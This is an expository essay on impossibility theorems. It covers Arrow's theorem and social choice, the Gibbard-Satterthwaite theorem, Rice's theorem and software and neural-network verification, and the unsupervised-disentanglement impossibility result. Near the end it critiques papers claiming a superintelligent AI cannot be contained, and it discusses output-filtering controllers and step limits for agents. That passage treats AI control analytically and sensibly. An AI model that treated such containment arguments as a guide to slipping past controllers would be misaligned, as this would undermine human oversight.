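By 1983, three decades into the dispute, Arrow agreed that nondictatorial Bergson functions exist, but the dispute continued well afterward. In *The Death of Welfare Economics*, Igersheim (2019) describes a conflict of more than fifty years that few economists know about. Arrow and Samuelson led two communities that disagreed about what social welfare is and how to use mathematics. Welfare economics was already declining as social choice theory grew, which may help explain why so few people checked the claim that social choice theory had refuted it. Fleurbaey and Mongin do not defend welfare economics as it was practiced then. Bergson and Samuelson had left the form of their function so open that nobody could use it to choose a policy.

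### Sen's answer

Sen questioned Arrow's restriction to rankings. Voting data suit elections but are a poor basis for judging welfare, because they leave out people who do not vote and do not show who is badly off. The impossibility disappears once a method may compare how well off different people are, even fairly crudely. For example, society could rank outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is in each. This rule always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, ignores third options when comparing two, and gives no particular person control. It requires judging only who is worse off, not by how much.

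Robbins would have objected that even this judgment is unscientific. Sen replies that we can make some comparisons even if we can't make them all. Few people would hesitate to say, for example, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. We can also compare incomes, or what people are able to do and be, instead of mental states, which can mislead because people in lasting poverty may learn to be content with little. Sen used this wider range of information in measures of poverty and inequality. In Dardashti's terms, he kept the goal and gave up an assumption.

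### Changing the conditions

Some conditions were not worth relaxing. Arrow required society's indifference to be transitive, meaning that if x ties with y and y ties with z, then x must tie with z. Sen found a method that meets the other conditions without this requirement. But Allan Gibbard showed that all such methods give power to an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and whose members can each block any strict social preference contrary to their own.

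Restricting the domain was more productive. Duncan Black had already studied single-peaked preferences in 1948, before Arrow's book appeared. Suppose a council is choosing a low, medium or high budget, and each member has a favorite and likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of members is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle. When members are lined up from the lowest favorite budget to the highest, the winner is the favorite of the median member, who stands in the middle. It beats any higher budget because the median member and everyone before them in the line prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to lower budgets. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern. The restriction is less useful when a decision involves several unrelated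 issues, because the options then have no natural order.

Other researchers weakened independence. The Borda count, for example, gives each candidate points according to their place in each voter's ranking. With four candidates, the points might run from four for first place to one for last. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins. This violates independence because no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

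Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" makes the condition sound more reasonable than it is. In the US presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot. In a related proposal, Eric Maskin recently weakened the condition so that society's ranking of two candidates may also depend on which others each voter places between them. A voter who puts several candidates between Gore and Bush probably cares more about the difference than one who ranks them next to each other. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only method that satisfies this weaker condition and some standard requirements of fairness and consistency. Its main drawback is that voters can change the result by ranking candidates dishonestly, as voter 1 in the example could have done by moving B to last place.

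Another approach collects grades instead of rankings. Voters grade each candidate from "excellent" to "terrible", and society ranks the candidates by their median grade. This method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grading. But the method works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters' standards can differ widely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility theorem applies.

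Sen argues that impossibility theorems are bound to appear near useful results like Maskin's. To single out one method, a theorist adds conditions until only one method satisfies them all, and one more condition may then rule out that method too. On this view, the number of impossibility theorems in a field is weak evidence of whether its problems have solutions.

### Strategic voting

Borda is said to have answered complaints about manipulation by saying that his method was intended for honest people. In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any method that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where at least three candidates can win and voters may have any rankings. Unless such a method is a dictatorship, there are cases where a voter can gain by submitting a false ranking.

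The impossibility again disappears when preferences are single-peaked. If the council above adopts the median of its members' stated favorites, a member who wants a budget below the median cannot gain by lying. Naming an even lower figure leaves the median unchanged, and naming a figure above the median can only raise it.

Mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good outcomes when people act on private information and their own interests, uses such restrictions. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to one bidder. Bidding less could lose the painting when it would have sold to that bidder for under $100, and bidding more changes the result only when the bidder wins and pays more than $100. Honest bidding is therefore always at least as good as any alternative.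 Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out some rankings of outcomes. William Vickrey analyzed this auction in 1961, and Leonid Hurwicz had begun the general theory by then, so mechanism design did not start as a response to the theorem. But the theorem showed why designers have to restrict preferences or accept something weaker than guaranteed honesty. Maskin took the second route and studied which outcomes a designer can secure when people respond strategically to one another.

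In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed instead to make manipulation too hard to compute, even though a successful false ranking might exist. They described a voting method for which finding the winner is easy but deciding whether one voter can manipulate the result is NP-complete. Many familiar methods lack this protection. Under the Borda count, a manipulator who knows the other votes can put the preferred candidate first and then fill each remaining place with any candidate who would still not overtake the preferred one. If no such candidate is left for some place, no ranking works. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulation is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which several countries use for public elections.

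These proofs offer less protection against manipulation than they seem to. The difficulty grows with the number of candidates, and with five candidates there are only 120 strict rankings to try. A worst-case result also shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate, whereas a safeguard should make nearly all of them hard to manipulate. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied elections with three candidates in which all rankings are equally likely. They proved that for any method that treats candidates equally and is not close to a dictatorship, a random voter who submits a random false ranking gains with a probability that shrinks no faster than one over the number of voters. Because of the assumption about rankings, their result does not settle what happens in real elections either. But anyone who relies on hardness needs evidence about typical cases, as cryptographers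 do when they choose keys.

### Institutions and later uses

RAND supported Arrow's work before anyone knew the answer, so the theorem did not prompt that funding. The Cowles Commission, an economics institute, published the resulting book. Riker later made the University of Rochester the center of a school that brought the theory into political science, and specialists have had their own journal, *Social Choice and Welfare*, since 1984. A footnote in Sen's Nobel lecture lists dozens of publications with related impossibility results. In *Is There Progress in Normative Economics?*, Mongin cautiously concludes that the move from the older welfare economics to social choice theory was progress. Sen (2014) is more enthusiastic, writing that the theorem and the work it inspired have greatly strengthened reasoning about collective decisions. Sen helped build the field, so he may not be impartial,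 but the methods for measuring poverty and inequality are evidence for his view.

Researchers have also applied Arrow's framework to problems in which criteria take the place of voters, such as engineering design and the choice between scientific theories. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues proposed that AI developers use social choice theory when they train systems on feedback from people who disagree. Arrow's conditions may not make sense in each new use. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that they don't make sense when someone weighs several moral values. She reasoned that a moral value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for combining values need not handle every possible combination of rankings.

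## Undecidability and the checking of programs and networks

Arrow's theorem applies to voting methods that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Similarly, the main theorems about checking software, Turing's on the halting problem (1936) and Henry Rice's extension of it (1953), apply to checkers that must be right about every possible program. Engineers can still prove useful facts about the software in aircraft and operating systems because they don't need a perfect checker. But some writers on AI safety have concluded from the same theorems that nobody can verify or contain an advanced AI.

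### Turing's and Rice's proofs

Suppose someone had a program H that takes any program P and any input x and always reports correctly whether P would stop on x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own code. D loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P loops. When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H cannot always be correct and therefore cannot exist.

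H would also be suspiciously powerful. A program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so H would settle the conjecture without any new mathematics.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, such as "it outputs 0 on some input", that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length.

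The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let Q be any program that has the property. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, write a new program that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. If P stops on x, the new program computes the same thing as Q, so it has the property. If P never stops, the new program never reaches Q, so it behaves like the endless loop and lacks the property. The checker's answer for the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops on x.

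The argument requires the checker to handle these artificial programs, and it does not show that any particular program is hard to check. Lipton (2009) points out in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* that a program must stop if all its loops repeat a fixed number of times, and that it is easy to see that most real programs stop.

### Giving up part of the goal

An ideal checker would take any program as input, always return an answer, and never be wrong. Rice's theorem rules out that combination, so designers of practical tools give up one of these three properties.

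Some tools accept false alarms. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the theory behind many of them, abstract interpretation, in 1977. A checker based on this theory keeps a rough description of each variable, such as a range, that is certain to include every value the variable can take. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and a program divides by x² + 1. The divisor must lie between 1 and 101, so the program never divides by zero. If the program divides by x − x + 1 instead, a checker that tracks only ranges does not use the fact that both x's are the same number. It calculates a range of −9 to 11 for the divisor and warns of a possible division by zero, although the divisor is always 1. Such a checker does not, however, miss real errors of the type it looks for.

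Patrick Cousot's group in Paris built one called Astrée for flight-control software, and refined its descriptions until the false alarms on that software disappeared. In 2003 the group used it to prove that the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contains no errors such as division by zero. The analysis took less than an hour and a half on a PC. Flight-control code is easier to analyze because it avoids features such as recursion.

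Other tools sometimes give no answer. Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft built Terminator to check whether a program, such as a printer driver, could hang the operating system by never finishing. For each loop, Terminator searches for a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever, such as the number of items left in a queue. If it finds one, the loop must end, but the search may fail even for a loop that does end. Lipton reports that the project has worked well.

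A third option is to check only programs written to be checked. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware), used a restricted part of the C language and designed the code and its proof together. People wrote the proof and a computer checked every step. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Few projects could spare the labor to write 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and the amount of labor required did far more than undecidability to keep verification rare.

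### The attack of 1979

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which made no use of Rice's theorem. They argued that verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and they argued that nobody would do this with a long, tedious proof about a program. They added that real programs keep changing and have very complicated specifications, the statements of what they are supposed to do. An earlier version with the same title predicted more bluntly that verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

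This was a forecast about what people would read, write and pay for, so, unlike Rice's theorem, it could be refuted by later events. Looking back in a note on *Letter to the Editor*, Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied at the time, calls the paper influential and credits it with excellent observations. But he thinks it reached wrong conclusions by comparing sensible engineers who ignored verification with the most naive supporters of verification, of whom he says there were unfortunately quite a few. As with *Perceptrons*, only grant records could show whether anyone lost funding because of it.

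Forty years later the forecast looked partly right. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, quotes the computer scientist Harry Lewis, who observed that verification was by then common for hardware but still rare for large software systems. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, considers the 1979 paper too pessimistic, given seL4 and CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. A reader's comment under Lipton's post describes a good test of that proof's value. Researchers used six years of processor time to feed random programs to compilers, and found errors in every compiler they tried, but none in the verified part of CompCert.

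Another reader of the same post argued that hardness results had shifted most verification research from trying to prove software perfect to trying to find more bugs at lower cost. That is one person's impression, but the new aim is typical of a relaxed goal.

Lipton has mixed feelings about the paper but stands by one of its questions, which is who proves that the specification is correct. If the specification is wrong, a flawless proof that the program meets it gives no protection, and better proof checkers cannot fix that.

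### Proofs written by AI

Language models have made these proofs much less expensive to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that the models are unusually well suited to this work, because a small, trusted proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude, in a project with another company, Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and reading them at one line per second without a break would take more than five years. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such proofs, but wrong to conclude that the proofs would be useless, because a proof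 checker can verify them without a human reader.

The project also based its specifications on the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project turned each test into a formal statement that the program does not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes, and Claude then proved it. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns a checker that must take programs as they are, and programmers can change a program that is hard to prove correct.

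These statements are easy to understand but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of Linux and one type of processor. A library could satisfy all of them and still return wrong answers.

### Satisfiability solvers

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability, the general version of 3-SAT, is NP-complete. Chip designers routinely need to solve satisfiability problems. For example, to check that a redesigned circuit still does the same job, they can write a formula that is satisfiable only if the old and new circuits differ on some input.

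Solvers improved greatly from the 1990s on, largely by learning from failed guesses. Suppose a formula includes the conditions "not a, or b" and "not a, or not b". If the solver guesses that a is true, the first condition forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver then adds "not a" to the formula, which prevents it from making that guess again. In a large formula, a single learned condition can rule out a huge number of assignments. Modern solvers regularly handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

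Cook's theorem still has consequences for these solvers. A formula can encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation using the basic rule behind these solvers has exponentially many steps. A standard solver can therefore fail on the formula for a few dozen pigeons, even if it can solve one that describes a chip. Industrial formulas seem to be easier because they have a lot of structure that solvers can exploit, although theorists have struggled to identify exactly which structure matters. Engineers can rely on a solver that usually works, as long as they don't need a guarantee that it will finish on the next formula.

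### Checking neural networks

An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always stops, and questions about a given network are decidable. A typical question is whether any small change to a particular image can alter how the network classifies it. A verifier must either prove that no such change exists or produce one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that even simple questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. Such networks can imitate logical formulas, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". Replacing a with 1 − a expresses "not a". A further unit detects inputs that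 are neither 0 nor 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at those two values. Deciding whether any input satisfies all the conditions is then the same as solving 3-SAT.

Each ReLU is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the rest is a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly, but n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states. Dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only very small networks, such as one with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution. It repairs these units one at a time and considers both states of a unit only when repairs fail, so for many units it never has to consider both.

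Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of ReLU states. They still used Reluplex to prove, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. They accepted that Reluplex would perform badly in the worst case, but cited satisfiability solvers as a reason to expect reasonable performance in practice.

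The field has since made a lot of progress. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Like Astrée, it calculates bounds on the values a program can produce, here layer by layer. When the bounds are too loose, it treats the active and inactive states of some units separately. The contest still includes the aircraft networks, with a limit of under two minutes per question, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. The largest network has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as each aircraft network. The second-place tool settled 3,108 questions, and its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's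 programming assistant.

The 94% success rate is a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a large modern system. Almost a third of the questions concern small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units. Only 18 questions concern the largest network, and some of these allow changes to a single pixel. The benchmark for testing verifiers on transformers uses two networks that classify only about 60% of images correctly. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

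Exponential growth still appears in practice. One of the organizers, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per question, the tool left 2,994 unsettled, including 14% of all the questions about one classifier. That classifier labeled 85% of the images correctly, but the tool could prove only 60% both correct and safe from small changes.

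Verifiers make mistakes too. The competition rules award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, yet the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which is already possible for the proofs about the 123 libraries.

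Lipton's question about specifications is harder to answer for networks than for libraries. The specification "No small change to this image alters the label" is precise, but it leaves out most of what people want from an image classifier. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what it means for a language model to be honest.

### Rice's theorem in AI safety

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, drew a much broader conclusion from undecidability. They assumed that someone had already written perfectly reliable safety rules in a programming language, and asked whether a controller could contain a machine far more intelligent than humans. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. The program causes harm only if the computation stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. They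 also assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, and concluded that containing it is impossible in principle. A journal published the paper in 2021, and outlets such as ScienceAlert reported that controlling a superintelligent AI might be impossible.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on an unusually demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require the controller to block the machine when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A controller that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless would fail this test, because it would sometimes block harmless actions. It would still keep people safe, just as Astrée produces some false alarms in order to avoid missing errors. Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss isolating the machine completely, but object that this would forgo its benefits. That is a serious worry, but the theorem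 doesn't show how much benefit would be lost with a cautious controller.

They also dismiss formal verification, on the grounds that it works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the world. The first part is weak, because engineers have verified an operating-system kernel written in C, which is a general-purpose language. People can write checkable programs in a language that also allows uncheckable ones. The second part is more plausible, since describing the world well enough to define harm may be impossibly difficult. But they began by assuming that this problem had been solved, so the theorem can't be what makes it hard.

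Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers" to show how hard such predictions are in practice. These are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, and no algorithm can identify them for every size. At the time, researchers believed that about forty remaining candidates with five internal states would never stop, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof. An undecidable problem can therefore have many solvable cases, including some that experts had failed to solve for decades.

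Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what such a machine might do, and the halting problem adds little support for it.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further, taking the halting problem to show that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". A program that adds two numbers is a counterexample. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses the same result and Gödel's theorem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. Undecidability means that every method of prediction fails on some cases, but a given system may still be predictable in the situations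 people care about.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call an AI aligned if a fixed "judge" function approves all its outputs. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but reply that developers can build systems that always stop. If such a network takes inputs of L bits, a checker can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. This makes alignment decidable but hardly practical, since even a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels allows about 10²³⁶ different inputs.

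Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as the system produces it, and to replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works for every system that always stops, if the judge always stops too, but someone still has to write the judge, which they recognize as the main difficulty. They also warn that an agent, which calls a language model repeatedly in a loop, may never stop even though each call does. A limit on the number of steps prevents this. Some programs can be verified even though they don't stop. An operating-system kernel is supposed to keep running, and the developers of seL4 verified theirs by proving that it handles each request correctly.

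Melo and colleagues recommend that researchers design systems with built-in guarantees instead of relying only on mechanistic interpretability after training. Rice's theorem does not support this recommendation, though there may be other good reasons for it. The theorem concerns methods that must work for arbitrary programs, whereas an interpretability researcher studies a particular trained network that performs a fixed amount of computation for each output. Their own argument implies that questions about such a network are decidable. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to answer them, and guaranteeing that a system will stop does not reduce it.

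## The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement

Statisticians call a description identifiable if enough data would single it out. When the data fit two descriptions equally well, a faster computer can't determine which is right. In 2018 computer scientists proved that the real factors behind a set of images aren't identifiable without labels, though finding them this way was a popular goal in machine learning. They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how existing methods performed in practice. Within about a year, prominent researchers were turning to methods that use some extra information. A similar problem now affects the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models.

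### What researchers wanted

Suppose a program draws pictures of a shape and chooses its size, color and position independently each time. A disentangled representation of these pictures is a short list of numbers that each track one of these factors, so changing the shape's color changes only one number. Researchers hoped such representations would be easy to interpret and would let a system learn new tasks from fewer examples. They wanted to learn these representations from the pictures alone because labeling is laborious, and with real photographs people may not know what the factors are.

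Most methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses each picture into a few numbers, with some random noise, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the picture from them. Training rewards accurate copies and pushes the numbers toward a simple distribution, usually independent Gaussians. The β-VAE, published in 2017, gave the second requirement more weight, and several later methods penalized statistical dependence between the numbers directly. If the real factors are independent and training pushes the learned numbers to be independent too, it seems natural to expect each number to represent one factor.

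### The theorem

Two factors are enough to show why this reasoning fails. Let z₁ stand for color and z₂ for position, and suppose each independently follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers,

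u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are also independent standard Gaussians. Raising u₁ alone changes both color and position, so this description is entangled. But a decoder can convert u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ before drawing, and it will then produce exactly the same pictures with exactly the same frequencies. The pictures therefore contain no evidence about which pair of numbers the program started from.

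Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same thing happens with any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere). The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one by converting each factor to its percentile and then to the matching Gaussian value, rotating, and reversing the two conversions. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the pictures are consistent with either set of factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled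 Representations* that even infinitely many pictures would not help to distinguish the two.

The theorem covers every possible way of generating images from factors. Locatello and colleagues wrote that disentanglement might still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method with suitable inductive biases could exploit. The theorem's lesson resembles that of the no-free-lunch theorems, but it is harder to dismiss by saying that the world is orderly, because the rival descriptions fit even orderly data perfectly.

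Researchers in signal processing had encountered the problem twenty years earlier. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, such as separate voices from several microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, rotations leave the solution ambiguous only when the sources are Gaussian, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains. But *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; fuller version published in 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function.

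Heights and weights illustrate their construction. The two are correlated, but a person's height is independent of their weight percentile among people of the same height, and these two numbers determine the weight. Likewise, a person's weight is independent of their height percentile among people of the same weight, and these two numbers determine the height. Either pair therefore qualifies as the independent sources of the same data. Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 article and say the main novelty of their own theorem is that it explicitly constructs completely entangled alternatives.

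### The experiment

Existing methods might still have worked if neural networks happened to be biased toward the right description. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, each at six strengths of its main penalty, on seven sets of mostly synthetic images. They trained every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Because they knew the true factors behind the images, they could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

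On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the other 41%. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Some runs scored well, but the researchers found no way to recognize them without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as the accuracy of the redrawn images, did not reliably indicate which models were good. When the researchers used the setting that scored best on one data set to train on another, it did at least as well as a random choice only 59% of the time. One of the main reasons for wanting disentanglement had been that it would let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but higher scores did not reliably bring this benefit.

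All the models used the same network architecture, and Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other choices. But the images were simple and their factors varied independently, as the methods assume, so real photographs would probably have been harder. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covers over 14,000 models and eight data sets. It reaches the same conclusions and adds that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

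### Information that removes the ambiguity

ICA researchers had already found a way around their own theorem by using the order of the observations. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, credit Sprekeler and colleagues with probably the first general proof that this works, in 2014. The proof applies to sources that are time series, each with a different pattern of correlation over time. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka then found less restrictive conditions.

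The 2018 paper generalizes these results to any auxiliary variable u that researchers observe alongside the data, such as the time of a recording or a class label. The sources must depend on u and be independent of one another given u. In the Gaussian example, suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in the morning, but the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the afternoon. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in the afternoon is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. They are no longer independent, so anyone who knows the time of each observation can rule them out as the sources.

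Ruling out every smooth alternative, not only rotations, requires more variation. With n sources, the main theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u that affect the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways. Given infinite data and a smooth, invertible mixing function, a researcher can then recover each source up to an invertible change of scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about u is the only one that is not weak or natural. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applied this approach to variational autoencoders.

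Pairs of images can also remove the ambiguity. If two frames of a video show the same color in different positions, z₁ stays the same but u₁ and u₂ both change. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that any model must be disentangled if it reproduces the distribution of such pairs and has the same structure as the process that generated them. No one has to label which factors the images share. The theorem assumes that the factors are continuous, independent and smoothly recoverable from the image, and that the number of factors that change is fixed and known. It also requires that each factor can be isolated by comparing two pairs that have only that fixed factor in common. For example, if one pair keeps color and position fixed and another keeps color and size fixed, together they isolate color. The researchers trained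 over 15,000 models on five data sets, and their methods reliably learned disentangled representations, even when the methods had to estimate how many factors had changed.

Other kinds of partial information give weaker guarantees. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, studied labels for some of the factors, pairs that share a known factor, and pairs ranked by a factor such as size. They split disentanglement into two properties. A learned number is consistent with size if the size stays the same whenever that number is fixed. It is restricted to size if changing only that number changes nothing but the size. Neither property implies the other. For instance, labeling only the style of each image does not guarantee that a model will separate style from content.

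Real factors often influence one another, as when the sun's position determines where shadows fall. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and these influences. Locatello and colleagues recommended causal ideas in 2018, and their work on pairs treats the second image as the result of an intervention on some of the factors. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists both the impossibility paper and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* among its publications. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) reviews the field, including work with auxiliary variables and with sparse causal models, in which the factors have few influences on one another. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also discusses decoders in which each factor affects only part of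 the output.

### Whether the theorem or the experiment caused the shift

Researchers in the field described the change as it happened. In October 2019, Shu and colleagues wrote that concerns about purely unsupervised learning had "spurred a shift" to weak supervision. The 2020 paper on pairs says that "the focus shifted back" after the impossibility result. "Back" is accurate, since many earlier methods had used labels or known relations between images. The two statements are not independent evidence, because Ben Poole is an author of both papers. Locatello also had a stake in the theorem being seen as important. A count of papers or grants by year would be better evidence.

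The experiment probably did more than the theorem to turn people away from unsupervised methods. The 1999 theorem had not stopped researchers from developing the β-VAE and its successors, and Locatello and colleagues themselves introduced their theorem with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly". Supporters could reply that networks have helpful biases, until the experiment showed that those biases were unreliable even on simple images. Shu and colleagues attribute researchers' interest in weak supervision to the brittleness of the unsupervised methods.

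The theorem had more influence on later work. It showed that a new method had to supply information that rules out the entangled alternatives, and both follow-up papers prove conditions under which their methods do this. The timing also helped, because researchers who gave up on unsupervised disentanglement in 2019 already had positive results to build on, whereas in ICA about fifteen years passed between the negative theorem and the first general positive one.

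### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers face a related problem when they use a sparse autoencoder to describe a network's activations as sums of a few learned features. The disentanglement theorem does not settle whether sparse autoencoders can find a network's real features, because it allows any decoder, while a sparse autoencoder's decoder only adds up features. Sparse autoencoders also assume sparsity, which can favor one description over others. For example, if z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0, only one number is nonzero, but after the 45-degree rotation both are (about 2.1 and −2.1).

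Even so, sparse autoencoders often learn different features when researchers retrain them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B. Runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that people should treat the features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

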